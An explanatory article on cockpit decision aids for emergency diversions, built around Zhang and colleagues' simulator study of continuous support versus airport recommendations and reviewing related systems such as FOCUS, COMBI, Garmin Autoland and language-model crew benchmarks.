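Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378 left Crete for Hanover in 2000, but its landing gear did not fully retract. The extra drag increased fuel consumption so much that the aircraft could not reach Hanover. According to Zhang and colleagues, the captain could have landed at nearby Zagreb but tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed just short of the runway.

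The captain had given up the original plan, so simple stubbornness does not explain the error. Flying to Vienna was a new plan, and it depended on an estimate of how much fuel the aircraft would burn with the landing gear down, a condition pilots seldom meet. In an invented example, a crew believes it has fuel for 90 minutes with the gear down, and Zagreb is 45 minutes away and Vienna 80. The crew expects to land at Vienna with ten minutes of fuel left. If the aircraft actually burns 15 percent more than the crew thinks, the fuel lasts 78 minutes and runs out before Vienna, though the aircraft would have reached Zagreb with half an hour of fuel left.

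The crew can discover the error by comparing the fuel gauges with the estimate, but it has to do so while Zagreb is still an option. After that, the crew has fewer choices with each airport it passes, even though the aircraft is getting closer to its chosen destination. The captain who avoided Hanover, by contrast, gave up the planned alternate to keep other options open.

A simulator exercise that Haslbeck and colleagues designed for 60 Airbus crews shows how quickly the fuel margin can disappear. The aircraft begins an approach with enough fuel for an hour. A hydraulic failure then leaves the gear stuck down, which doubles fuel consumption, so the 50 minutes or more that remained become about 25. The crew has to climb away, work through the checklists and choose a runway, and has 15 to 20 minutes of fuel left when it is ready for a second approach. A plan based on the consumption before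 the failure would be wrong almost at once.

Zhang and colleagues link decisions like the one on flight 3378 to poor situation awareness, often after an unstructured decision based on faulty intuition. They also cite the accident as an example of conflicting goals, which is a different explanation. The captain may have misjudged the fuel and needed better information, or may have known how small the margin was, accepted it to spare the airline trouble, and needed a different view of the risk. The fact that the flight ended short of the runway is consistent with either explanation or both.

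One possible defence is to give a plan B a limit like V1. Before reaching Zagreb, the crew could agree on the minimum fuel for continuing to Vienna, and land at Zagreb if the gauges showed less. The crew would choose the number while it still had both options, and at Zagreb would only have to compare two figures.

Airlines already have similar limits for landing. Crews are supposed to abandon an approach and climb away (a go-around) if certain criteria apply, for example if the approach has become unstable. A safety specialist, de Courville, told Flight Safety Foundation that some of these criteria were present in about 30 percent of fatal accidents each year. He added that the crews did not necessarily know this, since investigators identified the criteria afterwards. The figure also leaves out flights on which a crew continued and landed safely, so it doesn't measure how dangerous it is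 to continue.

A limit is therefore useful only if someone notices when the aircraft reaches it. On take-off, both pilots are watching for V1 and one of them says it aloud. Over Zagreb, no chime or change of colour would alert the pilots when the fuel fell to the agreed figure. They might miss it while discussing the landing gear, unless they had also agreed who would call it out.

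## An experiment on preparing for diversions in normal flight

Zhang and colleagues built an electronic aid that shows the state of every nearby airport on one screen from take-off onwards, so that pilots would already know their options if something broke. They tested it with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Only some of the pilots could use it to study the surrounding airports before anything went wrong, so the experiment bears directly on whether preparation in normal flight carries over into an emergency.

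### Four versions of one aid

The aid ran on a tablet beside a simulated Airbus A320. Its main screen showed a map of the surrounding airports. A table below the map listed each airport's runways, weather and facilities, the flying time to it and the fuel the aircraft would have left on arrival. Pilots could sort the table by tapping a column heading. The table updated as the aircraft moved, but the researchers had fixed the weather for each flight in advance, so what a pilot knew about it could not go out of date.

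There were four versions, and each pilot used only one of them, with eight pilots per version.

| Version | In normal flight | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not available | The plain table |
| Recommendations | Not available | The table ranked by suitability, with up to three recommended airports and coloured highlights |
| Continuous support | The table, with highlights for anything that could limit a diversion, such as a wet runway | The same table, with highlights adjusted to the event and no recommendation |
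| Both | The same as continuous support | The same as recommendations |

A yellow highlight meant that an airport barely met a criterion, and a red highlight meant that it failed. With the three AI versions, pilots selected the type of emergency and the aid changed its criteria to match. Pilots who had recommendations could also edit the criteria and see the ranking change.

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It scored each airport on each criterion, multiplied the scores by weights and added them up. An airport lost more points for failing a criterion than it gained for exceeding it. To use invented numbers, it might lose 20 points if the plane would arrive with ten minutes too little fuel and gain 5 if the plane would arrive with ten minutes to spare. The researchers argue that with so many criteria, a pilot would find the ranking about as hard to trace as the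 output of a neural network.

The design grew out of two mock-ups that Storath, Zhang and colleagues showed to pilots in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022). One gave hints about nearby airports throughout the flight, and the other ranked airports in an emergency. The pilots seemed to prefer the hints. The mock-ups completely covered only one emergency, a passenger's heart attack.

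### Reasoning towards an airport or back from one

Zhang and colleagues call the usual kind of aid recommendation-centric, because it appears when a decision is needed and recommends one. Continuous support also runs during normal flight, and highlights relevant facts without recommending a choice.

They expected the two kinds to make pilots reason in different directions. Forward reasoning works from the facts to a decision. Over the Brenner, a captain reasoning forward would consider the storms, the runways and the single engine, then choose Munich or Verona. Backward reasoning starts from a proposed decision. The captain would see Verona at the top of a list and look for something wrong with it.

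Zhang, the lead author, argues in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) that people given a recommendation must review an answer they had no part in producing, as well as make the decision. The more complex the decision, the more work the review takes. In the earlier interviews, pilots had said they would not trust such an aid blindly but did not want to check every recommendation either.

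The two directions of reasoning can be hard to tell apart in practice. A pilot who checks a prepared plan B starts from one airport and looks for flaws, as does a pilot who checks a recommendation. The researchers count checking plan B as forward reasoning because the pilot worked out the plan earlier and presumably remembers why it was good. If the pilot has forgotten the reasons, checking the plan is much like checking a recommendation.

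### The pilots and the three events

Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers. Their median experience was 2,500 flight hours, and ten had never diverted. On an airline flight, the captain would have made the final choice. The pilots flew alone, thought aloud, and only had to announce an airport, not fly to it.

Every pilot faced the same three events in the same order. Each flight began only a couple of minutes before the event, after the pilot had seen a map of the route.

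The first event was an engine failure in the climb from Geneva to London. A message identified the failed engine, ruled out a restart and included an instruction to secure the engine before choosing an airport. The aid favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, which has excellent facilities, and the researchers added a crosswind at Geneva to make turning back less attractive. They wanted pilots to agree with the aid and begin to trust it. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle.

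Next, a passenger had a heart attack over the open sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, on the way to Munich. The aid favoured Casablanca, the closest airport. The researchers expected disagreement, because four pilots who had helped refine the events beforehand said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and 31 of the 32 chose it.

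In the last event, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land there. The researchers based the event on the experience of the interviewed pilot who had avoided Hanover because so many other flights might divert there. The aid favoured Hanover and took no account of traffic, and the researchers wanted to see which pilots would consider traffic themselves.

### How many plans carried over

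The researchers reviewed the recordings of all 96 decisions and noted how pilots had reached them. They looked for two ways of using what a pilot had learned in normal flight. In one, the pilot had prepared a plan, such as where to go if something very urgent happened, and used it when the event came. In the other, the pilot had no specific plan but already knew the general situation, such as the weather, and looked up only what the event required, such as the distance to a hospital. Only the 16 pilots with continuous support, alone or combined with recommendations, could use the aid for this.

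| Event | Used a prepared plan | Built on general awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Heart attack | 8 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Destination closed | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

A pilot could do both. Some may have used a plan without mentioning it, so the true numbers could be higher. All the pilots who used a plan after the engine failure or the closure had continuous support without recommendations.

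The numbers are small. Because the same pilots flew all three flights, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many of them used a plan on more than one flight, which cannot be worked out from the published counts. An exact test of the drop from eight to two gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone) between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on that overlap.

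Zhang and colleagues attribute both low counts to a disruption between normal flight and the decision. Pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft's position changed significantly in that time, so they had to reorient themselves. After the closure there was no failure to handle, but most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. They now needed a suitable airport near Hamburg and had plenty of time to find one. The delay made the pilots' awareness outdated and the closure made it irrelevant, which are two of the four kinds of damage.

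The engine failure may well have done both. Charles de Gaulle is a little over 200 nautical miles from Geneva. Lyon is much closer, but only one pilot chose it, so nearly all the pilots preferred a well-equipped airport to a quick landing. If they had prepared for a very urgent emergency, as the researchers think most did before the closure, the plan would have been little use after the engine failure even if securing the engine had taken no time.

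### Signs that some awareness survived the engine failure

After the engine failed, all eight pilots who had only recommendations began with the airports at the top of the table. Six of the eight who had only continuous support found options in other ways, such as looking for airports they knew. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these pilots could still build on their earlier awareness to some extent.

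But four of the eight pilots without AI also came up with their own options, even though they could not consult the table before the failure. Six pilots with continuous support did so, and the difference between six and four, which is the relevant one for carry-over, could easily be chance. Only two pilots with recommendations did so, but that larger gap may show only that people tend to start at the top of a ranked list.

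Three of the pilots who had both kinds of support considered only the top recommendation, while none of the pilots with recommendations alone did so. The researchers suggest that the recommendation may have matched what these three had already seen in normal flight. The three pilots could also have trusted the aid more because they had used it for longer.

In interviews afterwards, nine pilots said that continuous support helped them get to know the aid and improved their situation awareness. One who had used it said, "If you're always plotting where you are, you already know a bit". The pilots were giving opinions about a system they had just tried, and they could not compare it with the other versions.

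### Decision times

The researchers timed each decision from when the pilot called up the aid, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot announced an airport. After the engine failure, pilots with any AI version decided faster on average than those with the plain table.

| Version | Seconds faster than no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 | −4 to 174 |
| Continuous support | 99 | 10 to 188 |
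| Both | 119 | 30 to 208 |

The intervals are wide because each group had only eight pilots. Continuous support could have saved as little as ten seconds or as much as three minutes, and the data do not quite rule out that recommendations alone saved no time.

These times are weak evidence that preparation survived the failure. Pilots with recommendations could not use the aid before the failure, yet they saved almost as much time as pilots with continuous support. The 14-second difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Most of the saving could come from highlights that help a pilot find the important entries in a large table.

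After the heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The researchers think this was because the recommendation confirmed a plan the pilots already had, and six of the eight used it that way. But the confidence interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster, and the p-value was 0.073, which the researchers call significant at the 10 percent level, a more lenient threshold than the usual 5 percent. Pilots without AI were about as fast as those with only one kind of support, probably because checking the nearest airport takes little time in any version. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry and the four groups took similar times.

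The timing method also favoured some pilots. After the engine failure, it left out any thinking pilots did about airports while securing the engine. Pilots with continuous support had also been looking at the table before the event, whereas the others first saw it for that flight when the clock started. Preparing is meant to move work to a quieter time, so a shorter time afterwards is a real benefit. But it could come from knowing where to look on the screen, without remembering anything about the airports.

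### Who thought of the traffic at Hanover

Overreliance means relying on an aid when it would be better not to. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic there. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of capacity and went elsewhere.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
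| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots without AI (95 percent interval 0.92 to 39). A one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, gave a p-value of 0.02. Pilots with continuous support were four times as likely as those without AI to do so, and pilots with both were three times as likely, but neither increase was statistically significant.

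The researchers had told every pilot that the aid considered only what was in the table. The result also agrees with an older study of 30 airline pilots, *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, in which Smith, McCoy and colleagues compared three versions of a planning aid. One version caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight.

Continuous support may have nudged pilots towards Hanover, although it did not recommend it. Berlin and some other airports had slightly wet runways, and the aid marked them in red. Pilots without AI mentioned this briefly or not at all, while many pilots with AI found the red hard to ignore even though they thought the runways were fine.

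The right-hand column of the table complicates the case for continuous support. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin for reasons other than traffic, which they had not considered. Continuous support alone did hardly better than recommendations at getting pilots to think of the traffic, which the aid left out: three pilots did so with continuous support and two with recommendations. Pilots with both kinds of support did as well on this measure as those without AI. Three pilots ignored the recommendations they were given and looked for their own options, and two of them thought of the traffic. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps, though pilots who ignore advice may be more independent anyway.

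Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, later wrote that continuous support had led to less overreliance than recommendations. Four pilots chose Hanover with continuous support, compared with six who were given recommendations. But if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about three times in ten. Zhang also notes in the dissertation that pilots with continuous support were still more likely to choose Hanover than those without AI.

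Two other features of the flight make the Hanover result harder to interpret. Pilots who asked learned that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so some may have chosen Hanover for that reason. Also, by the time Hamburg closed, the aid had already favoured two airports that almost everyone accepted. Pilots who met the closure first might have trusted the aid less.

### What the pilots valued

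Thirty of the 32 pilots said the aid was most valuable for giving a quick overview of a lot of information. Even the plain table impressed them, and several said that crews at some airlines fill in much the same table by hand for FOR-DEC. All the pilots accepted the highlights, although seven stressed that these had to make sense. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful.

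Seventeen pilots also wanted to know what the figures covered. They asked whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical failure. The last question matters particularly after an engine failure, because a margin calculated for an undamaged aircraft could look current on the screen and still be wrong.

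### How well the disruption explanation holds up

Zhang and colleagues predicted that recommendations would lead to backward reasoning and that continuous support would lead to forward reasoning. They proposed that a disruption stops pilots from using prepared plans only after seeing that pilots had used their plans on one flight and rarely on the other two. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the research on interruptions, but the experiment did not test it, because the researchers never varied the length of the disruption while keeping everything else the same.

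The heart attack was also more urgent than the engine failure, so a plan for an urgent landing suited it. It happened over the sea, on a route that short-haul pilots know for having few airports in reach. Some may have settled on Casablanca as soon as they saw the map. Over France, with many more airports to choose from, a pilot would have had more to prepare and less reason to settle on one.

The fixed order of the flights may also have affected planning. By the second flight, the pilots knew how the aid worked and that an emergency would come within minutes, so they may have prepared more thoroughly. This could explain why the number using a plan rose from two to eight, but not why it fell back to two on the last flight, when the pilots had even more practice.

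The researchers inferred situation awareness from what pilots said while deciding, rather than measuring it directly. Two of them agreed on a coding scheme using four transcripts, and the lead author then coded the rest. A pilot who did not mention a plan after securing the engine might have forgotten it, remembered it and found that it no longer fitted, or used it silently. Asking SAGAT questions just after the pilot secured the engine could have distinguished these cases.

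Pilots with continuous support also had both the table before the event and highlights afterwards, while pilots with no AI had neither. A version with the same highlights but no access to the table before the event would have shown how much of any benefit came from preparing.

Flying alone probably made the disruption worse than it would be on an airliner, where one pilot could have watched the map while the other secured the engine. The researchers tested pilots alone because pilots are hard to recruit, especially in pairs, and because they wanted to know how such aids affect a pilot's decisions, whether future cockpits have two pilots or one. But the failure was easier to handle than a real one in other ways, since a message named the failed engine and the pilots did not have to attempt a restart.

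The short stretch of normal flight could have weakened or strengthened carry-over. A couple of minutes gives a pilot little time to learn about the surrounding airports, so carry-over might be stronger after an hour's flying. But the pilots knew they would soon have to divert, whereas a crew on an ordinary flight to Rome has no such warning and may hardly look at the table.

### Follow-up work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment by December 2026. In a related study, Zhang and Reicherts compared two language-model aids for choosing investment funds to match an investor's profile. One aid recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they wrote. With the comments, people had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but they were evenly split on which aid they preferred. The study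 supports building on a person's own reasoning, but nothing interrupted the participants between making a plan and using it.

DLR, whose psychologists helped to create FOR-DEC, has developed aids for the same decision. Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots responded well to DLR's advisory system for choosing an airport in an emergency. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz tested a different tool, which ranks airports and takes into account how a fault affects the landing, with 14 pilots by video conference. One exercise involved a jammed rudder, which limits the crosswind for landing to 15 knots. The pilots rated the tool favourably overall, but they were not flying, and the malfunctions were not time-critical.

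*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) extends DLR's advisory system to normal flight, where it monitors the route and destination and identifies suitable alternates. Eighteen pilots who tried it in an A320 simulator found it easy to use and were willing to use it. Ternus argues that regular use would teach pilots how far to trust the system before they need it in an emergency. But the study measured usability and trust on flights without an emergency, so it could not show whether what pilots learned would carry over to one.

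In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested a cockpit assistant called AIR-DA in a DLR simulator, as part of a European research project. According to DLR (2025), the researchers wanted to know how the assistant affects situation awareness and workload. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* adds that they also asked how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

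## Decision aids that carry awareness into the emergency

The table that Zhang and colleagues built kept updating while pilots secured the failed engine, but few pilots then used a plan they had prepared. They still had to remember the plan themselves. To help pilots maintain awareness through an emergency, an aid would have to do more than keep its figures current, and the four kinds of damage suggest what else it should do.

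### What such an aid would have to do

The aid has to store the plan so that a pilot who has forgotten it can see it again. Suppose the A320's captain taps Munich on the map just after take-off to mark it as the place to return to, and gives "long runways" as the reason. According to the memory for goals theory, a cue works only if it was also there when the person set the plan aside, so the mark has to be on the screen before the engine fails. The reason should stay with the mark so that the crew can check whether the choice still makes sense.

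A mark alone could do harm if a storm had reached Munich in the meantime, so the aid has to keep updating the options while the crew handles the failure. It should show the distance the aircraft has to fly, including the turn and the descent, since distances on a map can mislead. When it cannot update a fact, it should show how old the fact is. When a figure changes, it should show the old one next to the new one, because a captain who remembers that Munich is 80 miles away may not notice that the display has changed to 116.

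To deal with irrelevant awareness, the aid has to re-evaluate every airport for the damaged aircraft. In an invented example, an A320 needs 1,500 metres to land and stop at Innsbruck, where the runway is about 2,000 metres long. The aircraft then loses a hydraulic system, which adds 40 percent to the landing distance. It now needs 2,100 metres and can no longer stop on the runway, although nothing at Innsbruck has changed. An aid can account only for failures that the aircraft's sensors report or the crew enters. No aid would have had a ready-made model of the damage on Qantas flight 32, so an aid should list the assumptions behind its figures.

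The re-evaluation depends on a correct diagnosis. If the A320 crew wrongly enters an electrical fault, the aid will rank airports for an aircraft with two working engines. The aid therefore also needs to compare the crew's explanation with the data and show what the explanation leaves out. Pilots seldom type in what they believe, but their actions give some indication of it. When the TransAsia pilot pulled back the lever of the working engine, a message that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 had lost thrust would have contradicted the mistake at the right moment. However, the Loganair captain missed cautions that were already on the display, so the message would have to appear where the pilot was looking.

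### Pointing pilots to what they have not seen

In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe a prototype of the startle assistant mentioned earlier, designed for a pilot flying an airliner alone. It uses an eye-tracker to establish where the pilot is looking. To calm the pilot, green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle, and the pilot breathes in time with it. A wristband vibrates once a second to imitate a slow heartbeat.

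To protect the pilot's awareness, FOCUS gives each flight parameter, such as speed or altitude, a score. While the pilot is not looking at a parameter, its score drops at a rate that depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. When the score falls below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the parameter on the display, and a more urgent one follows if the score keeps dropping. The box disappears when the pilot looks at the parameter.

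Five professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator. All five flew an approach interrupted by a lightning strike that disconnected the automatic systems, and three also flew a scenario in which cargo shifted just after take-off. The prototype could not yet detect startle, so an experimenter switched the support on. One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad of the prompt. Another said that he would have checked the right instruments anyway but that the boxes saved him time. The pilots rated the awareness support 3.85 out of 5.

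The breathing light did less well, because the pilots were too busy with the failed automation to pace their breathing. One realized only in the last cycle that he could follow the light. Nobody noticed the wristband or found the heart-rate display useful. The boxes also caused trouble. When pilots neglected several instruments at once, red boxes accumulated and the pilots were unsure where to look first. Some boxes stayed on while the pilot was looking straight at them, because the system did not detect glances at the heading and runway alignment.

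The study had five pilots and no flights without the assistant for comparison, so it could check the design but not establish a benefit. The pilots were unsure how far FOCUS would limit the effects of startle. The score is also a narrow measure of awareness because it records where a pilot looked. A pilot could look at every instrument and get a perfect score without having thought about where to land.

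FOCUS was one of six prototypes in HAIKU, an EU project on AI assistants in aviation, which had tested each of them once by February 2024, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. HAIKU later ran a second simulator trial of FOCUS with airline pilots, again using a lightning strike, and reported that FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly. This result is encouraging but hard to weigh without scores from pilots who flew unaided. Reviewers in the project also checked FOCUS against a list of human-factors requirements and raised 27 points. One was how the pilot could keep a strategic overview during the emergency, the part of awareness that a diversion depends on. The project ended in August 2025, according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*.

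FOCUS's designers want it to detect startle by itself. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, trained classifiers on heart, skin and breathing data from 34 people with no flying experience, who were doing a computer task loosely based on piloting. The best method told startle from surprise 85.7 percent of the time, and startle from ordinary work 88.8 percent of the time. If the second figure held in a cockpit, with errors equally common in both directions, an aid that checked the pilot every ten seconds would raise about 40 false alarms in the 360 checks it made each quiet hour. After an engine failure, the aid doesn't need to detect startle, because the aircraft's own warning can switch it on.

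*Digital Assistant in Aviation* (2025), a review by Causse, Imbert and colleagues, describes a similar aid called FETA. It compares a pilot's gaze with the recorded scanning patterns of 16 experienced airline pilots and plays a spoken alert such as "check speed" if the pilot neglects an instrument for too long. Five pilots tried it on simulated landings. They looked more at the neglected instruments, but on the easier landings their workload rose slightly and they held their speed less well. On harder landings, they tended to hold their heading better. Schwerd and Schulte later reduced needless alerts by checking whether the neglected instrument mattered at that moment, a judgment that crews also have to make after an engine failure.

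### Displays that log or replay an interruption

A pilot who looks up from a checklist needs to know what has happened in the meantime, and neither of these gaze-based aids records it. St. John and Smallman, who wrote about recovering from interruptions in changing tasks, worked with a display designed to do so. Experimenters interrupted people who were monitoring simulated air traffic for a warship. Some could then watch an instant replay of what they had missed. Others had a table called CHEX, which automatically detects significant changes and lists each one as a line of text. The table helped people recover, while the replay did little for recovery even though it appealed to users.

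A replay still leaves the viewer to notice the changes, which people do badly. Six minutes played back at 20 times normal speed take 18 seconds, and in that time the captain would have to spot a new weather symbol at Munich while the aircraft and clouds moved and the distances changed. A log lists changes that the computer has already detected.

A log of changes during a diversion would need a strict filter. If the table tracks five figures for each of 15 airports, nearly all the flying times and fuel figures will have changed after six minutes. The crew needs only the changes that could affect its choice, such as an airport becoming unsuitable or another becoming quicker to reach. A plain log would also miss the 16-knot crosswind at Munich, which has not changed since take-off but may now be critical. After an engine failure, the log therefore has to use the re-evaluation for the damaged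 aircraft to include unchanged facts whose significance has changed.

The naval operators also returned to the same task they had left. Nobody seems to have tested a change log with airline crews who return from a checklist to face a new question.

### Automatic planners for emergency landings

Other engineers have concentrated on the choice of airport. Around 2009, Nicolas Meuleau and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center built a prototype planner for damaged airliners. Once the pilot had regained control, it proposed landing sites and routes ranked by estimated risk, based on how the damaged aircraft could still manoeuvre, the weather on the way, the approach, the runway and the emergency services. NASA installed it in a full-motion simulator for airline pilots to try. The planner did the re-evaluation that irrelevant awareness calls for, but as a recommendation-centric aid, it started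 from a ranked list.

The planners now in service are in small aircraft. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells one called Smart Glide for engine failures in single-engine aircraft. When the pilot presses a button, it selects an airport that the aircraft can probably reach without power, steers towards it and can have the autopilot hold the best gliding speed. The pilot then lands the aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020, is for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can engage by itself. It chooses an airport based on fuel, weather, terrain and runway length, broadcasts messages to controllers, lands and stops the aircraft.

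Autoland completed its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, near Denver. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. According to the operator, both pilots remained able to fly but left it on because they were over mountains in cloud with a risk of icing. The system flew the aircraft well, but its automatic radio message wrongly informed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated.

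That landing is good evidence that a machine can choose a runway and reach it in an aircraft whose engines and controls work. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could do the same in an airliner with a failed engine, because airliners have more complex systems and need longer runways, and a conscious crew has to understand and approve the choice.

COMBI, HAIKU's planner for airline crews, makes proposals and leaves the choice to the pilots. The project estimates that a crew takes 12 to 15 minutes to find a new airport when weather closes both the destination and the alternate, while COMBI can propose up to three in less than a minute. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed interactive mock-ups to six airline pilots, using an imaginary flight from Marseille to Munich. The pilots could rank passenger comfort, airline profit and their own mental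 workload, and COMBI arranged its proposals to match. Safety was a fixed requirement.

The pilots preferred the version that always offered three routes. Another version offered only one route when the threat was minor, and pilots accepted it quickly, perhaps in some cases just because it was offered. Comparing more options took longer, so COMBI's speed saves less time than the estimate suggests if the crew is to think about the answer. Offering a single route preserves most of the saving, but does so by discouraging thought. These are impressions from observing six pilots without a cockpit.

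### Questioning the crew's explanation

Few aids try to correct a mistaken explanation. In the 1990s, German researchers built a cockpit assistant called CASSY that inferred what the pilot was trying to do, compared this with the situation and warned the pilot if the two did not match. Causse and colleagues also describe the Cognitive Shadow, which learns how an individual pilot makes a particular decision and notifies the pilot when a choice departs from its prediction. In a simulator test, three experienced pilots decided whether to continue or abandon unstable approaches that differed in 15 variables, and the program predicted each pilot's choices with about 89 percent accuracy.

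This protects pilots from an uncharacteristic lapse but not from a habit that no longer applies. Pulling against the autopilot after a lightning strike was probably characteristic of the Loganair captain, who had flown thousands of hours in an older type. The program could also flag a good decision. The pilot who avoided Hanover because everybody else would go there departed from the usual pattern for a reason that was not among the program's variables.

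An aid that challenges the crew's explanation of a failure should compare that explanation with the state of the aircraft. For example, it could point out that the left engine drives both the generator and the hydraulic pump that have stopped. Telling the crew that their behaviour is unusual gives them nothing to reason about, and they may have good reason to behave unusually in an emergency.

### Language models as crew members

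A language model could in principle do the remaining parts, such as storing a reason in the pilot's own words or explaining two warnings by one cause, but it would first need knowledge of the aircraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in the role of pilot monitoring in 73 simulated emergencies on two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper. The models could read instruments and operate switches, but the simulator changed an outcome such as "engine running" only if they had done the necessary steps. To succeed, a model had to reach every goal without breaking a safety rule, and a dangerous action still counted if the model later undid it.

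The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of attempts, and the weakest succeeded in 12.3 percent. Each model tried every emergency three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times in 53.4 percent of the emergencies. If its failures had been spread randomly across the emergencies, that figure would have been about 38 percent (0.726 cubed), so some emergencies were consistently harder for it than others. It also had mixed results on some emergencies, succeeding on one attempt and failing on another.

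Two-thirds of the models' failures were incomplete procedures, in which the model achieved the critical outcome, such as restarting an engine, but omitted something else. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed attempts reached every goal but broke a safety rule. Yuan and colleagues also found that several models justified actions with reasons that sounded right in general but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. The Loganair captain's belief about the autopilot was the same type of error.

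The models had no handbook or checklist, which no airline would accept for a real assistant, so an aid with the right documents would probably do better. Stronger models have also come out since. But the tasks left out everything that follows the checklist, including the choice of airport, and the models did not have to compete for a busy pilot's attention.

Whether a model would speak up is a separate question from whether it knows the procedure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks in small teams. One group of tasks draws on the accidents that led to crew cooperation training, such as the one at Portland. In these tasks, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem while the main deadline approaches, and the model has to steer the team back in time. The senior teammate follows a script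 of fixed lines, and other models judge each reply to decide which line comes next. Wu and colleagues scored a model only on tasks that it could solve alone.

GPT-6 Astra passed 94 percent of these tests, and four other leading models passed between 67 and 86 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the best overall score, passed 67 percent. The leading models averaged 88 percent at asking for a fact that only a teammate knew and 73 percent at acting on a need that nobody had assigned to them. An aid that watched the fuel while a captain worked on the landing gear would need both abilities. However, the tests were written conversations of three to eight rounds in which the teammate always had time to read the message, and a captain in the handling phase may not hear it.

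*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) addresses when and how a decision aid should give guidance. Wen and colleagues estimated pilots' workload from blood flow in their brains, and a language model adjusted the amount of guidance and whether it came as text, sound or images. Eight licensed pilots in a virtual cockpit finished their pre-flight tasks faster with it and spent more of the time at what the researchers considered a good level of workload. The tasks were routine and done on the ground, so it is unknown whether the method works in the first minutes of an emergency. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports that pilots flew simulated emergencies in a real aircraft with another digital co-pilot in July 2025, but that co-pilot was meant to reduce workload.

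### Where the aims conflict

Pilots may understand less as an aid does more, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with decisions in a car-navigation task, and then the system failed. People who had relied on full automation were slower to decide for themselves afterwards. They had perceived the information as well as others (Level 1) but understood it less well (Level 2). The loss was smaller when people had kept part of the decision. This suggests that an aid should do the work that needs no judgement, such as fetching weather reports and calculating landing distances, and leave the comparison of airports to the crew.

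*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that works through the checklist for shutting down an overheating engine when one of the two pilots is incapacitated. It shows each action with a countdown before carrying it out, and the remaining pilot can stop it. This could shorten the interruption and free the pilot to think about where to land. But the pilots who advised the designers considered cutting off an engine's fuel too serious to leave to the machine, and a pilot who has to watch each countdown is still interrupted. I think an aid should take over steps that a crew can easily reverse, but pilots should still identify the overheating engine themselves, because they need that understanding for everything that follows.

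Highlights help pilots find a fact but can also bias them, as the red marks on Berlin's slightly wet runways seem to have done in the diversion experiment. Removing highlights is a poor answer because it would leave the crew with a table of perhaps a hundred figures. The designer can reserve red for limits the crew cannot responsibly ignore, print the limit next to the figure, and let pilots switch off a criterion they consider unimportant. The aid should also name what it leaves out, such as traffic, though this is no guarantee, because the pilots in the diversion experiment had such a warning.

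New information also competes with the checklist for the crew's attention. Pilots using FOCUS had no attention to spare for its tablet once the emergency began, and the four pilots who tried Saunders and colleagues' assistant disliked its spoken narration because it might mask sounds they needed to hear. The aid could collect changes silently and present them when the crew finishes the checklist, since the A320 already tracks checklist completion. It should interrupt the checklist only when an option is about to disappear. If the Hapag-Lloyd crew had been working on a checklist as it approached Zagreb, a message held until the end would have come too late for the crew to use the best airport. These interruptions should be rare, and short enough for the pilot monitoring to read at a glance.

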